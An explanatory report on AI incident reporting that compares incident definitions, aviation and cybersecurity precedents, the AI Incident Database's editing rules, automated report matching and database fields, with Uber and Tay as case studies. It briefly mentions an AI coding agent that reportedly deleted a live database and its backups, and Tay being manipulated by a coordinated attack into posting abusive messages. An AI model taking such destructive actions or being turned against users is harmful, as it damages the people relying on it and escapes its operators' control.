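# AI incident reporting: what makes a report useful and how public incident records can improve AI systems

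## What an AI incident report is and what it is for

An AI incident report describes an event in which an AI system caused harm or nearly did. Journalists, companies, government agencies and private citizens all write these reports, and several organisations collect them in public databases. Much of the idea comes from aviation, where pilots, airlines and investigators have read reports of each other's mistakes for half a century.

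In December 2016, on the first day that Uber carried passengers in self-driving cars in San Francisco, a taxi driver's camera recorded one of the cars running a red light. Business Insider's *Video shows a self-driving Uber running a red light* describes the taxi stopping as the light turns red and, a few seconds later, what looks like a self-driving Uber rolling through the intersection while a pedestrian steps into the crosswalk. The car hit nobody. Uber blamed the person monitoring the car and suspended them. Two months later, Fortune (2017) relayed a *New York Times* report that the fault lay with the cars' mapping program, which had missed at least six red lights. The *Times* based its report on internal documents and two anonymous employees.

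The event is now *Incident 8* in the AI Incident Database, a public collection that editors build from published articles. The entry consists of one sentence (Uber vehicles ran red lights during street testing), some category labels and links to nine articles. A few of the articles give Uber's explanation, and more give the later one. The entry wrongly dates the event to 15 August 2014, more than two years too early, and a summary line wrongly lists pedestrians and motorists as "harmed".

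Suppose an engineer at another company wants to keep its cars from doing the same thing. If the engineer reads only the 2016 articles, they will retrain the human monitors. If they also read the 2017 articles, they will check the maps, which is better but leaves most of the useful questions open. Did the map lack those traffic lights, or have them in the wrong place? Did the cameras detect the red light, and did the software then ignore their input? How long did the monitor have to brake? What did Uber change afterwards? Uber's staff could presumably have answered most of these questions from the cars' logs, but none of the answers are in Incident 8's own text.

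### What counts as an incident

McGregor (2026) recalls in *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports* that the database's founders chose the word "incident" partly by ruling out alternatives in 2018. "Accident" and "failure" exclude intentional harm, "vulnerability" and "hazard" do not name events, and "crash" and "recall" are too specific. "Incident" is loose enough to avoid these problems, and its best-known definitions differ.

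The AI Incident Database defines an incident as an event in which an AI system played a part and which allegedly harmed, or nearly harmed, people, property or the environment. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) counts an event as near harm only if the system helped start a chain of events that could readily have ended in harm and something outside the system stopped it. For example, it is near harm if a robot moves dangerously until a worker cuts the power, but usually not if the robot detects its own abnormal movement and shuts down, because that safeguard is built into the system. The Uber case seems to qualify as near harm, since the pedestrian apparently stayed safe because of where they happened to be standing.

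The OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, draws the line at actual harm. Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*, define an incident as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system "directly or indirectly leads to" one of four kinds of harm:

- injury or harm to people's health
- disruption of critical infrastructure
- violations of human rights, or breaches of laws that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights
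- harm to property, communities or the environment

An event that "could plausibly lead to" such harm is an AI hazard, and Perset and Aranda explicitly include near misses in this category. Uber's car running the red light in San Francisco was therefore a hazard. The car broke the law, but traffic rules are not the kind of law on the list. If the car had struck the pedestrian, the same software error would have caused an incident.

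A third definition comes from the AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies) repository. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) quotes its current wording, which defines an incident as a sudden event that "causes or potentially causes harm", becomes known to the public, and takes the form of a disruption, loss, emergency or crisis. An older version, which *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) reproduces, did not mention harm. Near misses count under the current wording, so the Uber event probably qualifies, though it is debatable whether a car running a light is a disruption. Because the public must learn of the event, the same car running the same light would not have been an AIAAIC incident if the taxi had carried no camera and nobody had talked.

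In aviation, "incident" often means a milder event than "accident", which adds to the confusion. The AI Incident Database's *Defining an “AI Incident”* gives the example of a small cockpit fire, which is an incident if the crew quickly puts it out but an accident if it burns them in the process. The difference between the most serious grade of incident and an accident "lies only in the result", according to *ICAO severity classifications for occurrences*, a page from the Dutch air traffic control organisation LVNL.

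It helps to distinguish hazards, near misses and incidents, whatever a given database calls them. A hazard is a condition or event that could plausibly lead to harm but has not yet done so. A near miss is an event that would have caused harm had circumstances been slightly different. An AI incident, in the narrow sense, is an event that leads to harm, though broader definitions also include near misses. If Uber's map lacked a traffic light, the gap was a hazard from the day somebody loaded the map, and the car rolling past the pedestrian was a near miss. The OECD's term "hazard" covers both, while the AI Incident Database records a danger without an event separately, as an "issue".

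The value of a collection of incident reports depends a good deal on whether it includes near misses. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) cites a hospital study in which 82% of reported safety incidents did no harm and fewer than 1% did major harm. It also cites an estimate that near misses occur up to 300 times as often as harmful events. Nobody has shown that AI incidents follow hospital ratios. If they do even roughly, a collection that accepts only actual harm excludes most of the evidence, which comes from incidents that harmed no one.

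"Report" is ambiguous too. In the AI Incident Database, a report is a source document, usually a news article, such as the *Wired* story listed as *Report 1150*. The 6,173 reports in McGregor's title are documents of this kind, and several can cover the same event, as nine of them do for Incident 8. In aviation and in law, a report is usually something a person or company files with an authority, often with knowledge that no journalist has. An incident record is the database entry that describes one event and gathers the source reports about it. Atherton and McGregor warn that the database's editors do not independently adjudicate every claim.

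### Three older systems

The first model for AI incident reporting came from aviation, where it grew out of a near miss that too few people heard about. On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountaintop while approaching Dulles Airport in Virginia, killing everyone on board. Its crew had misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control and descended too early. Investigators found that six weeks earlier, a crew from another airline had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline had told its own pilots, but NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) recounts that no system existed for telling pilots at other airlines.

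The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) opened in April 1976 to fill that gap. Pilots, controllers, mechanics and cabin crew voluntarily send in their own accounts. An analyst removes whatever could identify the reporter and keeps the details of the event. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates the airlines, pays for the system, but NASA runs it. With certain exceptions, the FAA may not use the reports to punish anyone. NASA has received more than 2.3 million reports and issued over 8,150 alerts to organizations able to act on them, or about one alert for every 280 reports. ASRS contributes first-hand testimony about events that left no wreckage, the kind of testimony that Uber's two employees took to a newspaper.

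Wei and Heim call the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) the gold standard for voluntary reporting but doubt that the AI industry can copy it. The Federal Railroad Administration tried to copy it, again with NASA as the neutral operator, and only 23 of about 800 American railroad companies took part. This suggests that confidentiality and a trusted operator are not enough if companies see no benefit in joining. AI developers compete hard and have been reluctant to share technical information. They also have almost no labour unions, which help run some of the FAA's other reporting programs, and AI harms occur in many industries at once.

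The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates every civil aviation accident and selected incidents, determines one or more probable causes, and recommends ways to prevent a repeat, according to its *Aviation Investigation Classification*. *NTSB Investigation Process* explains that the board's proceedings do not exist to determine anyone's rights, liabilities or blame. Such an investigator would have asked Uber the engineer's questions about maps and cameras directly. Wei and Heim describe the investigation of AI incidents as still immature.

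The idea of giving each problem a shared name comes from cybersecurity. The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures list (CVE) has one numbered record for each publicly disclosed flaw, so that professionals can "ensure they are discussing the same issue" (CVE Program, *About CVE*). AI incidents have no common numbering, so the Uber event, listed elsewhere as Incident 8, is AVID-2023-V021 in the AI Vulnerability Database (AVID, 2023). Both records have the same one-sentence description, which doesn't give a cause.

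CVE numbers could not simply be extended to cases like Uber's maps, which nobody attacked, because a CVE vulnerability is a weakness that someone can exploit to damage a system's confidentiality, integrity or availability. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (2024) proposes a broader term, "flaw", for any unexpected model behaviour outside the intent and scope of the design. The narrower meaning is still used in practice. For example, OpenAI (2025), which assigns CVE numbers for its own products, describes its policy as covering technical security vulnerabilities. Maugeri (2025), in *AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs*, classified about 128,000 entries from 2021 to 2025 and found that about 1.57% were relevant to AI. That share is hard to interpret because nobody knows how many AI flaws there were to list.

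There are deeper reasons for the poor fit. Turri and Dzombak (2022) point out in *Why We Need to Know More* that problems in the older fields typically come from a faulty component that many systems share, whereas AI failures have so far tended to belong to one system in one setting. Turri (2026) adds in *Exploring the AI Incident Documentation Practice* that developers retrain models and update data after release, and that observers struggle to trace visible behaviour back to a cause. In Uber's red-light case, for example, the fault concerned particular intersections, the company could correct a map without outsiders noticing, and a bystander could not tell a car with a bad map from one with an inattentive human driver.

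The point about context has probably weakened since 2022, because many products now run on the same few general-purpose models. A fault in one of those models is more like a defective part that a whole fleet shares. But each deployer adds its own data, instructions and tools, so the same fault may look different across products.

### What a report can be for

Wei and Heim distinguish two goals of incident reporting, learning from past events and holding someone responsible for them, and note that few systems achieve both. A company that expects a fine will not volunteer its mistakes. Sidhu and colleagues find disagreement even about what a report should do for learning. A report might flag an event for investigation, give enough detail to explain the cause, or help analysts see a pattern across many events. These three purposes and accountability call for different information.

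An alert must be quick, but it only has to cover what happened, where, which system was involved, and whom to ask. The taxi video was enough to serve as an alert, and Uber said it was looking into the matter. Wei and Heim suggest that for severe events companies might file a short notice first and amend it as they learn more, so that an authority can respond before anyone understands the cause.

Explaining the cause takes much more information. Sidhu and colleagues list technical context, such as how people interacted with the system, what it did and how its permissions changed. They also list organisational context, including design changes after release, safeguards, and who approved what. In the Uber case, this would mean sensor logs, the map version, and an account from the suspended monitor. Usually only the developer or deployer has this information, so a database of news articles can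 seldom provide it.

Analysts looking for a pattern need less detail about each event, as long as people record the same facts in the same way every time. When a car runs one red light, it is easy to blame a careless human. It is harder to blame a human when the car's mapping program has missed six lights, but a report about a single intersection could not have shown that. To tell whether such failures are becoming more common, analysts also need to know the exposure, meaning how far the cars drove.

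Accountability requires names, decisions and the rules that applied. Fortune reported that Uber had put the cars on the road against explicit demands from California's regulators, arguing that the rules did not cover the company. That fact is useful to a regulator but not to an engineer correcting a map. ASRS deliberately removes much of this information, and NASA (2021) states that ASRS is not an accountability or enforcement system. McGregor sees the same tension for companies, since the data that would help them build better products is also evidence in a product liability case.

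Reporting does not have to be blame-free, as it is in aviation, to make people safer. Wei and Heim cite a study of American laws that require companies to report data breaches to state attorneys general. Consumer complaints of identity theft fell by 10.1% on average, possibly because the prospect of reporting deterred careless practices. If that explanation is right, the laws worked without engineers having to learn why particular breaches happened.

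It is fairer to judge an incident database, a reporting form or a law by these four purposes than by whether it is complete. Incident 8 works as an alert and names the company responsible, but an engineer looking for the cause has to work through nine conflicting articles. Other cases can be judged the same way, by asking which purpose the information can serve and whether it reaches someone who can act on it.

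## The AI Incident Database: a public record built from published accounts

The AI Incident Database, which holds the Uber entry, began in late 2018 as a spreadsheet. McGregor (2026), in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, recalls starting it because companies kept repeating the same mistakes with AI and nobody had built a shared record of them. The Partnership on AI, a non-profit coalition that includes several large AI companies, helped at first. The database opened to the public in November 2020, according to its blog. The Responsible AI Collaborative, founded for the purpose, now runs it.

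The 6,173 source reports that McGregor counted in May 2026 cover far fewer incidents. Editors number incidents in the order they enter them, and the numbering had just passed 1,470 at the time of McGregor's talk, so an incident had about four source reports on average. In September 2026, the newest incident on the AI Incident Database's home page was Incident 1681. The true total is probably a little lower than 1,681, because editors retire a number when they find that two records describe the same event.

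### How editors make a record

On 9 April 2026 the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell filed an emergency bankruptcy motion containing errors that an AI tool had generated. The AI Incident Database lists the event as Incident 1558, and Atherton and McGregor use it as an example in the current editing rules.

Anyone can submit a source. Submitters enter the web address, title, author, dates and full text of the article or document, and choose between "incident" and "issue". If they recognise the event, they can also enter the number of an existing incident. By August 2024, 96 named people had submitted reports, which came from about 1,200 websites. New submissions go into a queue that the public can view, which is listed with other tools on the AI Incident Database's *Apps and Summaries* page.

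An editor then compares the submission with the original source and asks five questions. Was there a specific event? Can the editor identify an AI system, at least by type? Did that system help cause the harm? Was there harm, or a credible near miss? Is the evidence good enough? The system is not considered a cause if the same harm would probably have happened in much the same way without it. The bankruptcy motion qualifies because its filing was a specific event that burdened the court and the parties with false material. If a colleague had caught the errors in a private draft, the case would normally not count as an incident.

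Many submissions fail one of these questions. Complaints from thousands of users are not enough to make a chatbot outage an incident, and a poor benchmark score does not qualify either. A security flaw that nobody has exploited is a hazard, which the database files as an "issue". McGregor, Paeth and Lam (2022) proposed that category because a backlog of risks without events had built up in the review queue. The editors announced in 2024 that they would align "issue" with the OECD's "hazard", but the October 2026 rules still use "issue".

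If the submission qualifies, the editor checks whether the event already has a record by searching the incident list for company names, places, case names and distinctive phrases. Later articles, lawsuits, recalls and regulators' notices about the same event go into the existing record. For example, if a robotaxi blocks an ambulance and a regulator later investigates, the regulator's notice becomes another source report about the obstruction. If a court sanctioned Sullivan & Cromwell over the motion, its order would join Incident 1558. An event without a record gets a new number, unless it repeats a known failure closely enough to count as a variant, explained below.

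For each new incident, the editor writes a title and a description of about 500 characters. The incident's date should be the day of the event if that can be established, otherwise the day harm first occurred, and only as a last resort the day an article appeared. The motion is therefore dated to the day it was filed, even if the press reported it later. The same rule would change the date of the Uber red-light incident from August 2014 to December 2016.

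Incident titles use words such as "reportedly" and "allegedly" when the facts rest on someone's claim. In August 2026, Incident 1558 was titled "Sullivan & Cromwell Reportedly Filed Emergency Bankruptcy Motion Containing AI-Generated Legal Errors". The version of this title in the October rules does not include "reportedly".

Finally, the editor labels the developer, the deployer, whoever suffered harm, and the systems involved. The editor pairs specific labels with general ones, such as the firm's name with "law firms" and the court's name with "courts", so that readers can find similar events at other firms. If the sources do not name the AI tool, the editor leaves the developer's name blank, and the rules warn editors not to guess it from a law firm's clients or from which product is most popular. More detailed labelling schemes add to these fields, and some of that work is automatic.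 For instance, MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a project that uses language models to classify the database's reports.

The rules contain no step in which an editor asks Sullivan & Cromwell which tool it used, what the lawyer typed, or who checked the result. The record can include these details only if a published source reports them.

### Events that do not fit the form

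The form is designed for events with a date, a system and a victim. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) reviews a collection of more than 750 incidents and describes four ways in which events don't fit that design.

Some events have no clear start or end. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, which brought down the government, officials wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. It is unclear when the algorithm entered the decision process, and therefore when the incident began. The end is just as hard to date, because families fell into severe financial trouble and many children went into foster care. The database lists the scandal as Incident 101, with a single date in 2018.

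It is also unclear how many incidents the scandal should count as. A single record keeps the story together, but the scandal then counts the same as one faulty legal filing. A record for each family would better represent the people involved, but these records would far outnumber the others in the database and require details that no newspaper printed. Paeth and colleagues describe this tension without resolving it.

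Disinformation campaigns raise the same problem, since they run for months, change as they go and cross borders. The editors have recorded a campaign as a whole when journalists describe it that way, and a single item when it has enough coverage of its own, as with a deepfake of Olena Zelenska, the wife of Ukraine's president. The October 2026 rules allow one record for a campaign and another for a video within it, provided the video has a date, target or consequence that somebody would want to look up separately. Under the rules, editors should not create a record for every post.

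Other failures repeat. The database has separate records for a Tesla that allegedly braked suddenly in a tunnel and caused a pile-up, and for Tesla's Autopilot mistaking the moon for a yellow traffic light. These are easy to tell apart because the failures differ, but many crash reports lack the technical detail to distinguish one crash from another, and official investigations group them. Incident 711, for example, covers a new federal investigation of Autopilot after more than a dozen fatal accidents.

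Repeated failures are a much bigger problem in software that millions of people use. If a chatbot had ten million users a month and gave one in 10,000 of them a false answer that did real harm, it would cause 1,000 incidents a month. Within two months, it would have caused more incidents than the database has recorded since 2018.

The database handles repeated failures with the **incident variant**, which McGregor, Paeth and Lam proposed along with the issue category. A variant is a separate event that involves the same AI system as a known incident, has the same or very similar causes, and does similar harm. Editors can group variants with the known incident instead of listing each one as a new incident. Readers can then see that a failure keeps happening, and the main list remains a list of different failures.

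Two crashes in Chicago show how narrow the definition of a variant is. In March 2026 a delivery robot from Serve Robotics reportedly crashed into a bus shelter, and two days later a robot from another company, Coco, did the same. The harm was similar, but the second crash was not a variant of the first because the robots came from different companies, so the crashes are listed separately as Incidents 1567 and 1568. By contrast, a single record, Incident 1547, covers Waymo robotaxis that reportedly drove into closed construction zones in two states.

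Variants keep the list from getting crowded, but only when somebody knows the cause. To call one Tesla crash a variant of another, an editor has to know that the same thing went wrong in both, which the articles tend to leave out. Under the current rules, editors should link two events as "related" instead if the system is unknown or the mechanism differs substantially. They may also open a new record for a true variant if grouping would hide who was involved or how an institution responded. The number of incidents therefore still depends partly on editors' judgement about which events need their own entry.

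Another difficulty arises when harm falls on society rather than on particular people. Incident 348 concerns YouTube's recommendation system, which allegedly showed more videos about election fraud to people who already doubted the election than to people who did not. The benefits scandal also harmed a society, but the families it harmed can be identified, whereas it is unclear whether these recommendations harmed any individual viewer. Calling the event an incident depends on the view that polarised political debate is itself a harm. Paeth and colleagues chose to include such events, but admit that they may be the hardest to analyse and to compare with others.

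The 2026 rules seem to have become stricter here. They now classify a study that finds a statistical pattern without identifying particular events as an issue rather than an incident. If the evidence for Incident 348 is only a difference in averages, an editor applying today's rules might not admit it as an incident. The stricter rule has a good reason behind it, since a record without an event has no date, victim or sequence of actions to learn from. But it makes fairness problems in particular harder to record as incidents. A hiring tool that slightly lowers the scores of older applicants may leave no single rejection that anyone can trace to it, even if the total effect is large.

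The last difficulty is missing facts. Paeth and colleagues distinguish facts that are unavailable to the public from facts that nobody can recover. Uber's internal documents were unavailable until employees took them to a newspaper. Facts cannot be recovered if the system never stored an activity log or if somebody destroyed the log. Even the developer of a language model may lack some facts, because customers can give the model their own data and connect it to other software. Causation is also hard to establish because it depends on what would have happened without the AI system, which nobody can observe.

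Compulsory reporting would therefore not fill every gap, though it could fill many of those where the information exists but is unavailable. Paeth and colleagues recommend recording the uncertainty. One of the database's labelling schemes does this by marking technical causes as "known" or "potential", which helps an engineer decide whether to test a cause or fix it.

### Matching reports to incidents by machine

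Editors spend time deciding whether a new article describes a known event, and articles about the same event can look quite different. The database's second incident took place in an Amazon warehouse, where a robot punctured a can of bear repellent. According to one headline, 54 workers were treated, and according to another, 24 were sent to hospital. A person who reads both articles soon sees that they describe the same event.

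In *Automating AI Failure Tracking*, Russo, Orlando and colleagues (2025) tested whether software could suggest which incident a report belongs to. They used an October 2024 copy of the database with 815 incidents and 3,805 reports, leaving out issues. They used three quarters of the data for training, an eighth for tuning, and the remaining 475 reports for testing. For each test report, the software ranked the incidents from most to least similar, and the researchers checked how high the correct one ranked.

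They compared several methods. BM25, a standard search formula, scores two texts by the words they share and gives rare words more weight. A variant adds search phrases written by T5, a language model. Cross-encoders are neural networks that process a report and an incident together and estimate how well they match. Sentence transformers turn each text into a vector, which is a long list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings have vectors pointing in similar directions. The software then compares two texts by the cosine of the angle between their vectors, which is 1 if the vectors point the same way.

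| Method | Correct incident in the top 3 | Correct incident in the top 10 |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 58.4% | 66.6% |
| BM25 with T5 phrases | 70.4% | 79.0% |
| Cross-encoders (two models) | 51.3% and 66.6% | 74.1% and 83.7% |
| Sentence transformers (three models) | 97.4% to 98.2% | 98.8% to 99.0% |

The best sentence transformer missed the top three for about nine of the 475 reports. Its score fell to 77.2% when it was given only the titles. It did slightly better on reports shorter than the median (98.9%) than on longer ones (97.3%).

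An editor choosing from a list of three would find this very helpful, but letting the software file reports by itself would be riskier. Russo and colleagues also give a mean reciprocal rank, which is the average score when each report gets 1 point if the correct incident comes first, 1/2 if second and 1/3 if third. The best model scored 0.963. Together with the 98.2%, this implies that the correct incident came first about 94% or 95% of the time, so software that always accepted its own first choice would have misfiled roughly 25 of the 475 reports.

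In another test, Russo and colleagues trained the model on growing amounts of data, starting with the 571 oldest training reports and adding 571 at a time. The share of reports with the correct incident in the top three rose from 92.1% to 94.0%, dropped to 88.3% in the third round, and then reached 95.3% and stayed there. They describe the improvement as consistent and do not explain the drop. They also do not explain why the final round scored three points lower than the main experiment, which used about as much training data.

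The bigger limitation is that every report in the test already had a matching incident, so the test did not measure whether the software could recognize a new event, which is the first thing an editor has to decide. Given an article about a new event, the software would still produce a ranked list of old incidents. A minimum similarity score might catch such cases, but Russo and colleagues did not test one. The model had also probably trained on other articles about many of the same events, because the researchers appear to have divided the data by report and not by incident. It would not have that advantage with incidents added since its last training run.

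Similar wording is also a poor guide in the cases editors find hard. Articles about the two Chicago bus shelters would presumably resemble each other closely, as would articles about two Tesla crashes on similar roads. Russo and colleagues acknowledge that their method can miss causes the text does not state, and that they have not yet tried it in the editors' work. On this evidence, the software is a good search tool for follow-up coverage but cannot yet be used to determine where one incident ends and another begins.

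### What published accounts can and cannot support

Better matching would not change what the articles contain. Critics often object that the database records what journalists happen to notice, and Atherton and McGregor largely agree. In their guidance for researchers, they expect wealthy countries, famous companies, spectacular events and English-language coverage to be overrepresented. Harm inside private organisations, harm to marginalised groups and harm that looks like ordinary administration are likely to be missing. The benefits scandal was harm of that last kind, and the press might have barely covered it if it had stayed small.

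Editors' choices also affect which incidents enter the database. Editors created 148 incident records between May and July 2026, compared with 101 between August and October 2025. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) attributes some of the new records to work through older articles. After seeing reports of manipulated videos around Kosovo's election, Atherton searched the local press and worked backwards in time. At least 15 of the 148 records concern Kosovo, a country of fewer than two million people.

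Those records partly correct the bias towards large countries, since hardly anyone outside Kosovo had covered the events. But they also make AI deception look unusually common in Kosovo, when the main difference may be that someone searched for incidents there. Likewise, a country with no records may be one that nobody has searched yet. Atherton warns against reading clusters like Kosovo's as measures of how often harm occurs, and the problem becomes more serious when people use the database to measure trends.

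How much editors can search depends on people and money. *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, objects that databases of this kind rely on reports from citizens, volunteer data entry and inconsistent donations. Unlike an aviation regulator, a volunteer database might stop recording incidents because a donor withdraws. To outsiders, the gap would look like a drop in incidents.

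The other common objection, that articles lack technical detail, is mostly right, but the database also includes sources other than journalism. Under its rules, a court filing, recall notice, official investigation or company disclosure is the preferred main source if the public can read it. Some sources are first-hand, such as the AI Incident Database's *Report 7027*, a post titled "How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More for AWS", by an engineer whose AI coding agent reportedly deleted a live system and its backups. Someone in that position can describe the tools and the order of events better than a reporter, but few people have both the knowledge and the freedom to write such a post.

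Companies have the knowledge, and McGregor had hoped that they and governments would contribute their own records. After eight years, they have not done so on the scale the founders wanted. McGregor blames the conflict between safety data and product liability, which has grown. In March 2026 a jury found Meta and Google liable in a trial over social media addiction, with about 2,000 similar suits pending. A lawyer at either company would have good reason to discourage engineers from writing down what caused an incident. Many companies keep bug reports and user complaints, which McGregor calls "incident analogues", but these stay inside the company.

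The main reply to both objections is that no other kind of public source covers such a wide range of incidents. A road safety regulator collects reports of crashes and a medical regulator collects reports of injuries from devices, but neither would record a false quotation in a court filing. The 148 records from May to July 2026 include 27 on scams and fraud, 25 on political influence, 19 on errors in legal and other formal documents, and 18 on robots, vehicles and other physical systems. The systems involved include a surgical navigation system, an earthquake alert service, a fuel-pricing tool and a name-reading system that reportedly skipped and misannounced graduates at a college ceremony. An engineer or official can learn from these records that a kind of failure exists in a field where nobody has a duty to report it.

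This reply is a good defence of published accounts in general, but a weaker one of this database. The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, which also draws on news articles, listed about 19,051 incidents and hazards in November 2026, more than eleven times as many as the AI Incident Database had numbered by September. The totals are not directly comparable, because the OECD's figure includes hazards and comes from automated processing of news. Still, the AI Incident Database can no longer be called the largest collection. Its advantage is that a person has read the sources and decided where each event begins and ends.

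Gaps in coverage matter most to people counting incidents. An engineer who needs one good example is hindered more by missing detail. The title of the Serve Robotics record gives a reported cause, that the robot failed to detect glass, and an engineer at another robot company could test for that right away. The title of the Coco record mentions only that a robot hit a bus shelter. Unless one of the record's source reports gives more detail, the engineer would have to guess whether glass was the problem there too.

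## What three public databases record and what they leave out

A robot's failure to detect glass is easier to find again if the database has a field for causes. In a 2022 poster and a 2023 conference paper, Turri and Dzombak examined which fields three public databases offered: the AI Incident Database, the AIAAIC repository and "Where in the World is AI?", an interactive map of more than 400 harmful and helpful AI systems. The table summarizes their comparison, which covers the databases as of 2022.

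| Subject | AI Incident Database | AIAAIC repository | Where in the World is AI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | Start and end dates | Year | Year |
| Place | Location | Country | City, state, country, coordinates |
| Sector | Sector, critical infrastructure affected, public-sector use | Sector | Domain |
| Organisations | Developer, responsible party, other named entities | Operator | None |
| AI system | Functions, techniques, autonomy, type of user, physical form | Purpose | None |
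| Data | Short description of inputs | None | None |
| Cause of harm | Probable level of intent | None | None |
| Type and size of harm | Type, near miss, uneven effects, deaths, financial cost, severity | General issues, transparency issues | Helpful or harmful |
| Law | Laws covering the incident | None | None |
| Response | None | None | None |

All three databases covered sector and location. Turri and Dzombak conclude that the databases failed to capture critical information about the causes of harm, its impacts and the responses to it. They are clearly right about responses, since no database had a field for them. The only field about causes was for intent, which separates malice from accident but doesn't help anyone find a fault. Their criticism about impacts seems harsh on the AI Incident Database, which had fields for deaths, cost and severity, but it fits the other two better.

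### Observable features and underlying factors

Turri and Dzombak borrow from genetics the distinction between phenotypical categories, which describe what people can observe about a failure, and genotypical categories, which describe its underlying factors. They think incident taxonomies rely too heavily on phenotypical categories and oversimplify the data, which makes those factors hard to identify.

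Three chatbots could insult their users for different reasons. One learned from abusive training text, another imitates whatever people wrote to it that day, and the third lost its filter in a faulty update. A database that records only "chatbot, entertainment sector, offensive content" would give all three the same entry, although each needs a different fix.

Adding a field called "cause" would not help much, because the people filling it in usually don't know the cause, but they can often describe the failure in more detail. If a chatbot's insults began in the first minute, the training text is a likely cause. If they resemble messages from earlier users, imitation is more likely, and if they started an hour after an update, somebody should check the update. This is why Turri and Dzombak want more detailed observations to help identify causes, with NASA's aviation reports as the model.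 They also suggest recording a system's inputs and outputs, its training and test data, and perhaps its weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Calling the data and weights "observable" is a stretch, since often only the developer can see them.

Readers of an incident record can identify a faulty update as a possible cause only if the record includes a timeline. Turri and Dzombak argue that AI incidents need longer and more detailed timelines than older reporting systems keep, including changes to the data and each retraining of the model. In slides from 2026, Turri notes that aviation reports follow a flight from loading to disembarkation. An AI system may fail because of data added months earlier, and its developer may retrain it the morning after the failure, after which nobody can test the version that failed. If a database records only the year, readers cannot tell whether the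 failure came before or after the retraining. Start and end dates for the harm are better, but they don't show when the system changed.

### Tay, field by field

Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that talked like a teenager, on Twitter on 23 March 2016 and withdrew it within 24 hours because it had posted racist, sexist and antisemitic messages. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 6* collects 28 source reports about Tay, roughly six times the database's average per incident in 2024, so an engineer is more likely to find the information they need there than for most incidents.

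The map's fields would reduce Tay to a title, a year, a domain, the verdict "harmful" and a place. City and coordinates mean little for a program that talked to people over the internet. AIAAIC's 2022 fields would add Microsoft as the operator, conversation as the purpose and offensive content as the issue. The AI Incident Database has much more, and a copy of its record from 2024 contains these entries:

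| Field | Entry for Tay |
|---|---|
| Date | 24 March 2016 in the main field, 23 March in a later label |
| Developer and deployer | Microsoft and Taybot |
| Harmed party | Twitter users |
| Type of failure | Specification, robustness, assurance |
| Physical form | Software only |
| Autonomy | Medium |
| Type of user | Amateur |
| Public-sector use | No |
| Data inputs | Twitter users' input |
| Type of harm | Exposure to toxic content |
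| Main cause of the risk | AI |
| Intent and timing | Unintentional, after deployment |

Several of these entries are doubtful or unhelpful, besides the one that lists the chatbot among its own developers. The field for type of failure has three options: the system did not do what its designers intended (specification), its inputs or surroundings made it unsafe (robustness), or nobody could adequately monitor or control it (assurance). Whoever labelled Tay chose all three, so the entry doesn't narrow down the type of failure.

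"Medium" autonomy means that a human oversees the system's decisions. But according to one source report in the AI Incident Database, in which an outside expert discusses Tay's design, no human made the final decision about what Tay would post. That sounds like "high" autonomy by the scheme's definition.

The entry for data is incomplete because it covers only what came from users. Fortune (2016) reported at the launch that Microsoft had trained Tay on anonymised public data and that Tay would also record conversations to tailor its replies to each person.

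The entries for cause and intent, "AI" and "unintentional", also leave out the deliberate attack that Microsoft blamed for Tay's behavior. *“Not Understanding” was Tay’s Vulnerability?* (Durusau, 2016) quotes at length from an apology by Peter Lee, the head of Microsoft Research. Lee blamed "a coordinated attack by a subset of people" who had exploited a vulnerability, and admitted a "critical oversight" by the company. The labels are still defensible, since Microsoft did not mean Tay to behave this way.

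An engineer building another chatbot would still not know:

- what the vulnerability was, since Lee did not explain it in detail, as Statt pointed out in *Microsoft apologizes for ‘offensive and hurtful tweets’ from its AI bot*
- which public data Microsoft had used, and how it had filtered them
- whether users' messages changed the model itself, or whether Tay only stored and reused them
- which kinds of abuse Microsoft had prepared for, and why its preparations missed this one
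- how long Tay posted offensive messages before somebody noticed, and who could switch it off
- why Xiaoice, an older Microsoft chatbot that, according to Fortune, was talking with 15 million people in China, had not made similar headlines
- what Microsoft changed before Tay went back online

The record's description ends with Tay's removal. Only the list of source reports shows that Tay returned briefly, posted about smoking drugs in front of the police and went offline again, so the return is easy to miss. It may be the most useful part of the story for an engineer, because it tested whatever Microsoft had repaired. The kind of timeline Turri and Dzombak want would list the launch, the first offensive message, the shutdown, the repairs, the return and the second shutdown.

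Like the Tay record, other incident records often give developers too little information, according to several critics cited in *From Incidents to Insights* (2025). Better database fields would have shown Tay's return, but nobody could have recorded the vulnerability in them because Microsoft did not disclose it.

### Which gaps have closed

The gap in recording responses has narrowed most. Atherton and McGregor now define an incident response as a concrete action to investigate, contain, correct, compensate for, regulate, litigate or otherwise address an incident. Tay's record is marked "Responded" and identifies Lee's apology as Microsoft's response. This is an improvement, but readers have to open the apology to find out what Microsoft did, and it contains few technical details.

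Both surviving databases have also expanded how they classify impacts. A second labelling scheme from CSET, used by the AI Incident Database, has fields for how clearly the AI system was linked to the harm, how serious any tangible harm was, and whether people's access to services such as health care or voting suffered. *A Collaborative, Human-Centred Taxonomy of AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Harms* presents new harm categories for AIAAIC. Abercrombie, Benbouzid and colleagues (2024) designed them partly because they found that earlier categories catered to practitioners and governments and overlooked the wider public. According to *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development*, however, AIAAIC made its harm data available only to premium members.

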